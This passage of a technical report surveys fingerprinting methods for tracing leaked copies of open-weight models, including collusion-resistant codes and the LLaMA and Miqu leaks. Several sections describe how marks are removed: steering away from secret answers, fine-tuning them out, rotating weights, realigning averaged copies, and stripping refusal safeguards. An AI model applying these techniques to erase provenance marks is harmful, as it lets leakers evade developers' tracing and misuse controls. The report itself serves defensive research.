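Gloaguen and colleagues say that fingerprinting methods based on weights or activations have so far been robust and hard to notice, but are usually impractical because the verifier rarely has the suspect model's weights. This objection doesn't apply to a tampered model posted for download on a public site.

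### Making thousands of different marks

Adding a random pattern to the weights requires no training, but teaching a model secret answers normally requires a separate fine-tuning run for each recipient. If each run cost $20, fine-tuning 10,000 copies would cost $200,000.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced these runs with a generator that the developer trains once. The developer describes the fingerprint in words, giving a secret trigger and the response it should produce, such as a user's ID. The generator turns the description into an adapter in a single pass, and the developer merges the adapter into the model. In tests on 15 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 96% to 100% of 300 new descriptions produced a working fingerprint.

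Chen, Chen and colleagues used a weak test of whether a fingerprint worked. A fingerprint passed if the trigger made the model's response significantly more similar to the intended one, at the 5% level. They did not test whether a verifier could pick the right user from a long list. A test with a 5% error rate, applied to 10,000 recipients, would produce about 500 matches by chance. The adapters also lowered scores on one general knowledge test for 14 of the 15 models, by up to 5.5 percentage points, although the average over three tests rose for most models.

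### Survival after ordinary edits

Gloaguen and colleagues compared their statistical signal with two question-and-answer methods, Perinucleus sampling and an older method that uses random strings. They applied common edits to three models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) and ran each detection test five times. The table shows the number of combinations of model and edit in which all five runs found the mark.

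| Edit | Random strings | Perinucleus | Statistical signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general or mathematical data | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Pruning 20% or 50% of the weights | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The signal also survived fine-tuning on French conversations, although each answer then contained less of it.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, who developed Perinucleus sampling, report much better results for fine-tuning. In their own test on Llama-3.1-8B, 77% of 1,024 secret answers survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions. With 8,192 answers, over 60% survived. Gloaguen and colleagues also fine-tuned on Alpaca in some tests and never detected the mark afterwards. They used instruction-tuned models and required a minimum number of correct answers for detection, while Nasery, Hayase and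 colleagues used a base model and counted individual answers. These differences may explain part of the gap, but neither study shows which result a developer should expect.

Prompt2Fingerprint's marks survived 8-bit quantization, with success rates between 94% and 100%. Most also survived fine-tuning on Alpaca and on medical conversations.

Merging is a particular problem because the other model's weights dilute the mark. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues merged a marked Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's instruction-tuned version by averaging the weights:

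| Share of the marked model in the average | Secret answers that survived |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 20% | 11% |

With the 70-question scheme, a 50% merge would leave about 43 answers readable. That could be enough to identify the recipient, provided the lost answers can be recognized as missing and aren't misread as the wrong bit. A 20% merge would leave only about seven. To reduce such losses, a method called MergePrint chooses questions that still work after simulated merging, then trains the answers into the model.

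### Removing a mark on purpose

Tests with ordinary edits show only how often a mark disappears by accident. A leaker who knows about fingerprints can choose edits that target the mark. In the weight example, Anna's ordinary changes were ten times as large as the mark but disturbed the score by only 1%, because they pointed in unrelated directions. If she knew her pattern, she could subtract it exactly, however well it withstood random changes. This would take a change only a tenth as large as her ordinary ones and would hardly affect the model.

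Leakers usually don't know a fingerprint's secret questions or keys, but they may know how the method works and what traces it leaves. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods against a host who has the weights and knows the method but not these secrets. For nine of them, the host could stop 94% to 100% of the verifier's queries from revealing the fingerprint, usually with little loss of quality.

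Memorized answers were vulnerable because the model is unusually confident about them. The host's software can detect this excessive confidence and steer the model towards a different answer. Against Perinucleus sampling, this worked every time and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 5%. A developer could make the model less confident, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase the answers more easily. MergePrint failed because its questions look like gibberish, and even a model as small as GPT-2 could recognize them so that the host could refuse to answer.

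Methods that didn't depend on one exact question did somewhat better. One of them teaches the model invented facts about fictional novels. When the verifier asked each question in four different wordings, the attack on a Llama model fingerprinted this way succeeded about 70% of the time.

The statistical signal was the hardest to remove. The attack on an earlier version succeeded for 65% of queries and preserved 92% of the model's usefulness. The signal was meant to appear only in answers about health, but it leaked into other text. This let the attackers estimate which tokens were green and make the model avoid them.

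Even if the attack succeeds 65% of the time, the developer can still detect the signal by checking many answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues judged each answer separately and counted the attack as successful if the signal was no longer significant at the 1% level. In the other 35% of answers, the signal was still detectable. In 100 answers from an unmarked model, the verifier would expect about one such result by chance, so 35 would be overwhelming evidence. The researchers note that the verifier could combine several queries. They tested the attack on small models, and it may work differently on larger ones.

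Most of these attacks also require control of the software that runs the model. Someone who uploads a weight file doesn't have this control, because the developer can download the file and run it with ordinary software. The leaker would therefore have to remove the mark from the weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) describes a tool called MEraser that attempts this in two rounds of fine-tuning. The first breaks the link between the secret questions and their answers, and the second repairs the damage to the model's other abilities.

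The 100% success rates therefore apply to hosted services, and a published file may be easier to trace. How much easier depends on how well tools such as MEraser remove marks that differ between recipients.

### A fingerprint based on refusals

Xu and Sheng's own method takes its evidence from refusal, the behaviour that tampering removes. They give a model thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal activations at the end of each prompt. For each layer, they subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusing. They then average these directions over most of the layers and compare the result with that of another model. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

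Independently trained models had similarities close to zero. Quantized copies scored at least 0.97 against their originals, and merged models between 0.67 and 0.79. The method assigned all 76 derived models in the main test to the right family.

Xu and Sheng found that the fingerprint partly survived direction removal, even though direction removal uses almost the same measurement to find what it deletes. In two Llama models whose refusals other people had removed, the similarities fell to 0.47 and 0.50, still far above the values below 0.1 for unrelated models. One possible explanation is that a model without refusals still processes harmful and harmless prompts differently, for example because it recognizes their topics.

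The evidence is thin because it comes from only two models. Both appear from their names to be versions of Llama 3, but the original listed for comparison is Llama 3.1, so part of the drop may be unrelated to refusals. Xu and Sheng also did not test an attacker who tries to erase the fingerprint, which could be done by rotating the residual stream and the refusal direction with it. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a random rotation would typically bring the similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The developer could undo the rotation by comparing vocabulary tables, but would have to do so before measuring the similarity.

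Even if the fingerprint survives, it identifies only the model family, because Anna's and Ben's copies of the same model have the same refusal direction. The developer could make the directions differ by giving each copy different safety training, but the fingerprint would then be in the part of the model that every tamperer changes.

Putting a recipient's mark somewhere else is better, but doesn't guarantee that it survives. The fine-tuning tests described above used general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and French conversations, so they do not show what happens to the mark when someone trains the model to answer harmful requests or removes its refusal directions.

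### Accusing the wrong recipient

If the developer misses a fingerprint, the leaker escapes, but a false match can harm an innocent recipient. The risk of a false match grows with the number of recipients, because the developer compares the suspect model with every recipient's fingerprint.

For Perinucleus sampling, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues derive a limit on the chance that an unmarked model gives at least m of M secret answers, when the developer picked each answer from k candidates:

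exp(−(2/M)·(m − M/k)²)

Suppose k is 3, each recipient has a separate set of questions, and the developer accuses anyone whose set matches well enough.

| Rule for accusing a recipient | Limit for one recipient | Expected false matches among 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 of 10 answers match | 1 in 7,200 | Up to 1.4 |
| At least 60 of 100 answers match | 1 in 1.5 million | Up to 0.007 |

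Ten matching answers would be good evidence in an ownership dispute, where there is only one claim to test, but they are not enough to single out one of 10,000 people. The longer test is much safer, even though it allows for 40 lost answers. The formula is also conservative, since most of the unmarked models the researchers examined gave the secret answers far less often than one time in three.

The formula assumes that nobody else knows the secret answers. If Carl learns Anna's questions and answers, he can train them into his own copy before publishing it. Anna's fingerprint would then be in a model she never had, and asking more of her questions would only make the match look stronger. Carl would also have to remove or damage his own fingerprint, because otherwise the developer would find both.

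The developer could also frame Anna, having created her mark. Existing safeguards deal mainly with false claims of ownership. Chain & Hash computes the answers cryptographically from the questions and a secret key, so a dishonest person can't search for questions that somebody else's model happens to answer suitably. This doesn't stop a developer from planting Anna's genuine mark in another copy. Gloaguen and colleagues expect courts to require other evidence of ownership, such as training records. In a case against Anna, the comparable evidence would be account records from the site where the model appeared.

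### Secret questions that become public

A host who suspects a test can record the secret questions and block them in future. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that each question works only once, which is one reason they wanted a model to be able to hold thousands of them.

The number of queries needed to identify a copy's recipient depends on how the developer assigns the questions. If 10,000 recipients each have their own ten questions, checking a hosted model against all of them takes 100,000 queries. If all copies contain the same 70 questions and only the answers differ, 70 queries are enough. But once those 70 questions become known, every recipient can look up the answers in their own copy and train them away. A model with room for 24,576 question-answer pairs could hold about 350 such sets, although fine-tuning would then erase more of the answers.

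The developer can test a downloaded model in private, but may still have to reveal some of the questions in court. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *iSeal* that a defendant could pass these questions on to other people, who could then remove the fingerprint from their own copies. The researchers try to make revealed questions useless for this purpose.

In iSeal, a trusted authority creates a secret key, which determines an encoder, a small neural network that the developer keeps separate from the model. The encoder scrambles texts, and the developer trains the model to recover the originals. In a dispute, a judge picks a text from a secret list, scrambles it and sends it to the suspect model. If the model returns something close to the original, it has the fingerprint. An error-correcting code allows for answers that the host has altered. The judge uses a different text each time,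 and someone who has seen one scrambled text and its original can't easily work out other pairs without the encoder.

Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal proved ownership every time on 12 models and against more than ten attacks, including attempts to unlearn revealed pairs. It has about 10³⁸ possible keys, far more than any developer needs for its recipients. But using iSeal to identify recipients, rather than to prove ownership, would require a separate training run for every key. A host might also be able to recognize iSeal's scrambled queries, as it might with MergePrint's.

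The developer can test for a statistical signal repeatedly without running out of questions, since any question in French will do. A host who discovers which topic triggers the signal can refuse to discuss it, but this makes the service less useful. To prove a match in court, the developer might have to reveal the key, and anyone who has the key can work out which tokens to avoid. If each recipient has a different key, revealing Anna's key doesn't help Ben remove his own mark, though he might still find it by comparing his copy with someone else's.

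## Collusion between recipients and codes that resist it

Anna can't see the fingerprint in her own copy. If she puts it next to Ben's, however, every difference between the two may be part of a mark. Suppose the developer gives each recipient eight bits and hides each bit in a different part of the model:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
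| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The copies differ at positions 3, 6 and 8. Anna and Ben can choose either bit at each of these, so they have eight combinations. If they take Ben's bit at position 3 and Anna's at positions 6 and 8, they publish a copy with the fingerprint 01001001. Seven of its bits match Anna's and six match Ben's. If that happens to be Carl's fingerprint, all eight match his, and the developer accuses the wrong person.

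One person can do the same by obtaining several copies under different names, so the number of colluders, c, is really the number of copies pooled.

### Averaging marked weights

Colluders can average the weights of their copies instead of studying the differences one by one. In the earlier scheme that scores how closely a model's weights follow each recipient's secret pattern, averaging c copies divides each colluder's score by c.

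In the example with a million marked weights, the leaker's ordinary changes disturbed the score by about 1% of the mark's full strength. If ten recipients averaged their copies, each recipient's score would still be ten times the disturbance, so the developer could identify all ten. If a hundred did, the scores would be no larger than the disturbance.

Colluders can do better than averaging. At each marked weight they see at most two values, one slightly above the original weight and one the same amount below it, so they can restore the original by taking the midpoint wherever their copies differ. With random patterns, five colluders all have the same value at only one marked weight in 16, and ten colluders at one in 512. Their scores would fall to about six times the disturbance with five copies and about a fifth of it with ten. These figures follow from the formula and assume that the copies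 are otherwise identical.

### The marking assumption

The only evidence left after this attack is where all the colluders' copies agree. Boneh and Shaw built their 1990s work on collusion around the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a mark only at positions where their copies differ. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues call these the detectable positions in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*. Anna's and Ben's copies agree at positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so their published copy will contain 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 there whatever they do.

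The assumption is reasonable for films. People who compare two copies of a film can see which scenes differ, but they don't know which other scenes are marked, and damaging all of them would spoil the film. A model's weights are easier to change all at once.

Averaging satisfies the assumption, because the average of identical values is the same value. At a detectable position, averaging may produce a value between 0 and 1, but with a two-symbol code the developer can count an unclear reading as either 0 or 1. Škorić and colleagues note that this does not make the code less secure.

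Fine-tuning violates the assumption because it changes all the weights, including those where the colluders' marks agree. If it makes only some of these marks unreadable, a longer code can compensate. *The Blob* (2020), a paper on tracing in settings where attackers can inspect everything, gives the required increase in length as a factor of (1 − q)⁻², where q is the share of undetectable positions that colluders can erase. The code must be 23% longer if they can erase 10% of these positions, four times as long if they can erase half, and a hundred times as long if they can erase 90%.

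When the marks are secret questions and answers, an undetectable position is a question that all the colluders' copies answer in the same way. A tracing code can't help, though, if one recipient can remove the mark alone. As described earlier, Nasery, Contente and colleagues could steer a single copy away from its secret answers without comparing it to another. Some attacks, such as training an unmarked model to imitate a marked one, erase nearly all of the mark.

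### Boneh and Shaw's code

A tracing code assigns bits so that any combination the colluders can make still points to at least one of them. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on marking location data, gives a small Boneh-Shaw code for four recipients, here with names added:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 111 | 111 | 111 |
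| Ben | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| Carl | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| Dora | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The developer shuffles the nine positions in a secret order, the same for everyone. If Anna and Carl collude, they find six positions where their copies differ, but they can't tell which belong to block 1 and which to block 2, because only Ben's copy distinguishes the two blocks. If the blocks are long, any choice Anna and Carl make will put about the same share of ones in both. A large jump in that share from block 1 to block 2 is therefore evidence that Ben took part. Because only Anna's copy has ones in block 1, a single 1 there is evidence against her.

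Three positions per block are too few to identify a colluder reliably. Suppose the published copy contains 001-011-111. The paper's simplified rule accuses Ben, because his block is the first with mostly ones. But under the marking assumption, the 1 in block 1 must have come from Anna, and she and Carl could have produced the whole string without Ben. The increase from one 1 in block 1 to two in block 2 could easily be chance.

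This code also needs another block for every additional recipient, so it would be far too long for thousands of recipients. Boneh and Shaw shortened it by combining it with a second code. According to Škorić and colleagues, the combined code's length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so doubling their number makes the code about 16 times as long.

### Tardos's code

Tardos reduced the growth to the square of the number of colluders in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*, so that doubling their number only makes the code four times as long. The code works as follows:

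1. For each position, the developer draws a secret bias p between 0 and 1. Values near 0 or 1 are much more likely than values near 0.5, because the probability density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)).
2. Each recipient independently gets a 1 at that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a copy turns up, the developer reads its bits and calculates an accusation score for every recipient. Wherever the copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)).
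4. The developer accuses everyone whose score is above a threshold.

Tardos ignored positions where the copy has a 0. A later, symmetric version, which *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) describes, counts these as well:

| Bias p | Both have 1 | Copy has 1, recipient has 0 | Both have 0 | Copy has 0, recipient has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3 | −0.33 | +0.33 | −3 |
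| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3 | +3 | −0.33 |

Sharing a rare bit with the published copy is more suspicious than sharing a common one, so it adds more points to a recipient's score. For an innocent recipient, the gains and losses cancel on average. For example, if p is 0.1 and the published copy has a 1, an innocent recipient has a 10% chance of gaining 3 points and a 90% chance of losing a third of a point.

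The extreme biases limit what colluders can change. Five colluders all have the same bit 77% of the time at a position with p = 0.95, but only about 6% of the time at a position with p = 0.5.

Tardos's choice of density also makes the colluders' strategy almost irrelevant to their average score. If k of the c colluders have a 1 at some position and they publish a 1, their combined score there is (k − cp)/√(p(1 − p)). Multiplied by the density and by the probability of k ones, this is proportional to the derivative of pᵏ(1 − p)ᶜ⁻ᵏ. The integral of that derivative from 0 to 1 is zero unless k is 0 or c. Positions where the copies differ therefore add nothing to the combined score on average, whichever bit the colluders publish. The positions where they all agree raise it by an average of 2/π, about 0.64, per position of the code. (This ignores a small cutoff that keeps p away from exactly 0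 and 1.)

With m positions, the average colluder scores 2m/(πc). Innocent recipients average zero, with a standard deviation of √m. The colluders' average must be several times this standard deviation to stand out, so m must grow in proportion to c².

### The length of the code

Tardos's formula for the length is

m = 100·c²·⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where ε is the probability of accusing a particular innocent recipient and the brackets mean rounding up. For five colluders and ε = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code needs 35,000 positions. Among 10,000 recipients, the chance of accusing any innocent person would be about 1%. Strictly, Tardos proved the formula only for seven or more colluders. A code for seven needs 68,600 positions and also works against five.

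Tardos also proved that code length must grow at least as fast as c² for large groups (*Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes*), so later researchers tried to reduce the constant factor. The table gives approximate code lengths for five colluders and ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Constant | Positions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35,000 | Tardos's formula |
| About 45 | 15,800 | Numerical search by Škorić and colleagues, accepting more missed colluders |
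| 4π², about 39.5 | 13,600 | Proof by Škorić and colleagues for large groups |
| 2π², about 19.7 | 6,800 | The same, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution |
| π²/2, about 4.9 | 1,700 | Later result given in *The Blob* |

The shorter lengths are approximations for large groups, so they may be inaccurate for a group of five. Skoric and Oosterwijk (2012), in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*, also calculated lengths for small groups. The simple averages above still support the last row, because with 1,700 positions a colluder would score about 216 on average, more than five times the innocent recipients' standard deviation of 41.

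Recent fingerprints for image generators hold 48 bits. That gives 281 trillion patterns, more than enough to tell recipients apart if nobody colludes, but even the shortest collusion-resistant code in the table is 35 times as long. For films, Škorić and colleagues cite a typical rate of seven bits per minute, or 840 bits in two hours. That is enough to resist three colluders, according to the formula that gives the shortest codes.

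Language models can hold longer codes. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 secret question-answer pairs into one model. If each answer encoded a 0 or a 1, the model could hold every code in the table except the longest. If fine-tuning then erased 40% of the answers, the shortest code would have to grow from 1,700 positions to about 4,700, which would still fit. However, some of the fine-tuning tests described earlier erased far more than 40%, and nobody appears to have tested such a code in a language model. Marks in the weights themselves can have millions of positions, so their limit is how well the marking assumption holds.

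### Codes designed for averaging

If colluders only average their copies, the result contains more information than a string of bits, because the strength of a mark shows what share of the colluders had it. Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, use this to identify every colluder instead of at least one. Their example has five recipients and four positions:

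| Recipient | Code |
|---|---|
| Anna | 0110 |
| Ben | 0100 |
| Carl | 0011 |
| Dora | 1001 |
| Emil | 0000 |

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl average their copies, and the developer knows that at most three people colluded. The marks then have strengths 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Because the strengths are in thirds, there were three colluders. The zero at position 1 rules out Dora. Of the others, only Carl has a 1 at position 4, so he must have taken part. After subtracting Carl's share, the developer finds that the other two colluders' marks average 0, 1, 1/2 and 0. The full-strength mark at position 2 rules out Emil, which leaves Anna and Ben.

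The method requires the unmarked original, which a model's developer has. It also assumes that all colluders contribute equally, which Jiang and colleagues justify by arguing that nobody wants to take a greater risk than the others. One person with three copies has no such concern and could mix them in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The developer could still solve this example, since position 4 gives Carl's share directly, but the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover colluders who combine their weights in other ways, such as taking the halfway value.

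### Averaged image generators

Fei, Dai and colleagues tested averaging on Stable Diffusion v2, an open-weight image generator, in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (June 2026). The developer reads a copy's fingerprint from the images that copy produces. Without collusion, detection was perfect. After two recipients averaged their copies, four existing methods detected a given colluder's fingerprint only 41% to 53% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴. Even at that false-positive rate, a search through 10,000 recipients would produce about one false match.

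The attack required no training and hardly affected image quality. Fei and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so lower is better. The unmarked model had an FID of 23.26, and averaged models had between 23.65 and 27.79.

The results closely match what we would expect if, at each position, the averaged model showed the bit that most of the colluders have. Two random fingerprints agree at half of their positions. At the other half, the result matches each colluder about half the time, so each should match 75% of the bits. The table extends this calculation to larger groups and compares it with the averages for three existing methods and for Fei and colleagues' method.

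| Copies averaged | Expected match | Measured match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75–77% |
| 3 | 75% | 72–77% |
| 5 | 69% | 67–71% |
| 10 | 62% | 61–64% |
| 20 | 59% | 56–59% |

If this explanation is right, averaging did not change the marks wherever the colluders' copies agreed, as the marking assumption requires. A tracing code should then work in these models if the models can hold enough bits. Fei and colleagues doubt that they can, and also object that such codes identify colluders only after the colluders have made a combined model. Fei and colleagues therefore tried to make the combined model useless.

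### Making averaged copies useless

Fei and colleagues add a small module to the part of the generator that produces the final image. The module's settings encode the recipient's fingerprint, and the developer can calculate them for a new recipient without further training. For each recipient, the developer then reorders the module's 128 channels, rescales them and flips some of their signs, without changing the images. Averaging two copies therefore mixes unrelated channels. Similar function-preserving changes are used against model merging.

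| | Averaged without these changes | Averaged with them |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 23.55 | 79.51 |
| Bits that match each colluder | 75% | 75–76% |
| Detection at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ | 47% | 47% |

The changes ruined the images but did not restore tracing. Adding even 10% of a second copy caused severe damage. Colluders did no better by averaging more copies, choosing each weight at random from one of two copies, or always taking the larger of the two weights.

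Colluders could try to realign their copies before averaging them. Fei and colleagues discuss this only in theory. They assume that the colluders know the method but not the secret random numbers. With 128 channels, there are about 10²⁹² possible combinations of orders and signs, so they conclude that trying them all is infeasible. They report no tests of other ways to realign the copies.

The size of the search space is a poor measure of security here, because weight matching doesn't try every order. In the formulas for the module, each channel's list of incoming weights is the same in every copy apart from its position, scale and sign, so Anna and Ben could match their channels with 16,384 comparisons. They could then undo the changes and average their copies, which would give the results in the middle column of the table. This is an inference from the formulas, but the successful attacks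 on similar defences against merging make it likely. If so, the changes would stop only colluders who average without realigning their copies.

The fingerprint withstood some attacks by individual recipients. More than 90% of its bits were still correct after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, and deleting the module raised the FID to 185. But the fingerprint is entirely in the final part of the generator, and the original version of that part is public for Stable Diffusion v2. A leaker could put the original back, which should remove the fingerprint without harming the images. A developer who wanted to use this method would therefore have to keep the unmarked version of that part secret.

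### Secret questions that several copies share

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues studied collusion between companies that each receive a marked copy of a language model. If every copy has its own secret questions, the companies can send each incoming question to all their copies. If one copy's answer differs from the others, the question may be a test, so the companies can give another copy's answer or refuse to answer.

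The remedy is to let copies share secrets. The developer makes one pool of question-answer pairs and includes each pair in each copy at random, with the same probability. To test a suspect service, the developer asks it all the questions. Each time the service gives a secret answer, every recipient whose copy contains that pair gets one point. The developer accuses the recipient with the most points.

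The tests used 2,048 copies and three colluders, and each copy had a 0.243 probability of including any given pair. With at least 2,048 pairs in the pool, or about 500 in each copy, the developer almost always identified one of the colluders. The colluders tried giving the most common answer, giving the least common answer, refusing whenever their copies disagreed, and using the strategy that works best in theory.

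A rough calculation shows why this works. The probability that all three colluders have a given pair is 0.243³, so they share about 29 of the 2,048 pairs, which they can't recognize by comparing their copies. Each colluder therefore gets at least 29 points, while an innocent recipient has only about seven of those pairs. The colluders can cast suspicion on others by giving secret answers that only one of them has. If they give another 29, an average innocent recipient's score rises to about 14, but the colluders' scores rise to about 39.

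The accompanying proof assumes that if all the colluders' copies give the same answer, the service must give that answer too, which Nasery, Hayase and colleagues call a unanimous response. This is the marking assumption applied to answers, and the attack by Nasery, Contente and colleagues on single copies violates it. The proof guarantees only that the developer finds one colluder.

The number of pairs the proof requires also grows very quickly. For five colluders among 10,000 recipients and a 1% chance of failure, its formulas give a pool of about 29 million pairs, with 2.9 million in each copy. Fewer might be enough in practice, as they were for three colluders. Tardos's formula gives 35,000 positions for five colluders. Much of the difference arises because every pair has the same low probability of being included in a copy, so five colluders rarely share one. A developer could instead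 vary the probability from pair to pair, as Tardos did.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues don't expect large groups of colluders, because running five models for every question takes five times the computation. That argument applies to colluders who compare their models' answers, but not to those who average the weights, because the average is a single model and takes no more computation to run than one copy. Averaging is also the obvious choice for someone who wants to publish a tampered model as a file.

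Nasery, Hayase and colleagues tested averages of a marked copy and an unmarked model, but not averages of several marked copies. Pairs that all the colluders share would probably survive averaging, because every copy has learned the same answer. If a pair is in only one of three copies, that copy makes up a third of the average, and the merging tests described earlier suggest that some of these pairs might survive too. Fine-tuning the averaged model would weaken them further, but the paper leaves such combined attacks to future work.

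## Gated distribution and the leaks it has suffered

A tracing code can at best lead the developer to an entry in its own records, such as "variant 4,172". The records must also show who received that variant, and they can't if people download the model anonymously from a public site.

Tracing requires gated distribution, in which the developer gives weights only to approved, identified recipients. A website could give every visitor a different variant without asking for names, but one person could then download ten copies to compare, and the developer couldn't distinguish that person from ten separate visitors.

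### From application to response

A gated release of individualized copies involves six steps:

1. Identity check. The developer verifies who the applicant is and whether they have a suitable reason for wanting the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest following biomedical databases such as dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give data only to trusted users and require them to protect it.
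2. Agreement. The recipient promises not to pass the copy on. Most current open-weight models come with no such restriction. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* lists models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute them.
3. Building the variant. The developer creates a copy with the recipient's fingerprint and perhaps other differences.
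4. Logged delivery. The developer records who received which variant and when, and sends it in a way that prevents other people from using the same link.
5. Monitoring. The developer searches public sites for leaked copies and tries to read their fingerprints. Copies that people exchange in private may never come to its attention.
6. Response to a leak. The developer can ask websites to remove the files, question the recipient, refuse to give them further models or go to court.

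The first step limits how many people a gated release can serve. Even if 1% of gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads came from new applicants, OpenAI would have 30,000 applications a month to review. If each reviewer handled 50 a day, that would be full-time work for about 30 people. An automatic form would be cheaper, but applicants could give false names.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta apparently had no way to tell one recipient's copy of its first LLaMA models from another's. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the models on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. The largest had 65 billion parameters. Applicants could come from universities, governments, civil society or industry laboratories, and Meta said it would decide case by case.

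Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that about a week later, a user called llamanon posted a torrent, a file for peer-to-peer downloading, on the message board 4chan. Other people soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests for these copies, alleging copyright infringement. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* found that one of the GitHub repositories had gone offline. A torrent, however, has no single host that can remove it.

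Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Futurism's *Loose Lips* says the source was most likely somebody with early access. Given Meta's remark, the source may instead have obtained the files without approval.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them and what technical safeguards it had used to prevent the model from spreading (US Senate, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead of sending them the weights. In the senators' view, Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from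 Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

The letter also reports that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a relative in trouble who needs money, while LLaMA complied. Restricted access was therefore Meta's main protection against misuse, and people who downloaded the leaked files had few safeguards to remove. If a model does have safeguards, a leaker would also have to tamper with it to remove them.

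Neither Vice nor the US Senate letter mentions a mark that could identify the recipient of the leaked files. Meta may have used one without saying so, but the senators' question about technical safeguards suggests that they did not know of any. A mark might have shown Meta which account the files came from, but it would not have stopped the torrent.

VentureBeat reports that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an open-science approach. In the following years, Meta made its models easier to get. In 2025 it released the Llama 4 series, its most advanced at the time, with open weights. Özcan and colleagues note that it did so without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. According to AI Central, the Llama models still have a custom licence, unlike the models of Meta's main competitors.

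### Mistral, 2024

Less than a year after the LLaMA leak, somebody leaked a model from the French company Mistral, and this time the company publicly attributed the leak to a source. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded it to Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and someone posted a link on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, users noticed that it resembled Mistral's models, partly because it used the same prompt format. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

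Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that this was an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it (Dataconomy, 2024; The Decoder). He called the leaked version "quantised (and watermarked)".

Mensch did not explain in his statement how Mistral identified the source. Mistral may have used a mark unique to that customer, but "watermarked" could also refer to an ownership mark that was the same in every copy.

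Mistral may not have needed a mark to identify the leaker. Mensch said the company had trained the model so that it could start working with "a few selected customers". Account names, access logs or a confession could have been enough to find the source among so few. If there were ten customers, four bits would have been enough to give each copy a unique mark.

Even a unique mark would normally identify only the customer, because its employees all use the same copy. To find the employee, Mistral or the customer would have needed other evidence, such as records of who had opened the files. A developer could give each employee a separate variant, but colleagues could then easily compare their copies.

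It is also unclear whether the leaker changed the model. In *Might consider attribution*, a Hugging Face discussion of the upload, one user asked whether the leaker had quantized the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral itself had given partners a quantized version. Neither user gave evidence. Users also mentioned that people had converted the files back to 16 bits, which changes the format but cannot restore the precision lost in quantization.

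Mensch commented that the uploader "might consider attribution" but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. They were still online when VentureBeat published its report, which mentions no penalty for the employee. Mistral's mild response therefore provides little evidence about whether tracing deters leaks. The case is also a poor test of tracing among thousands of recipients, because the number of customers was small.

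### Gates as a temporary stage

Some developers now restrict access at first and publish the weights later. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI then let more people use it through its servers. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework that contains this account, so the account is not independent.

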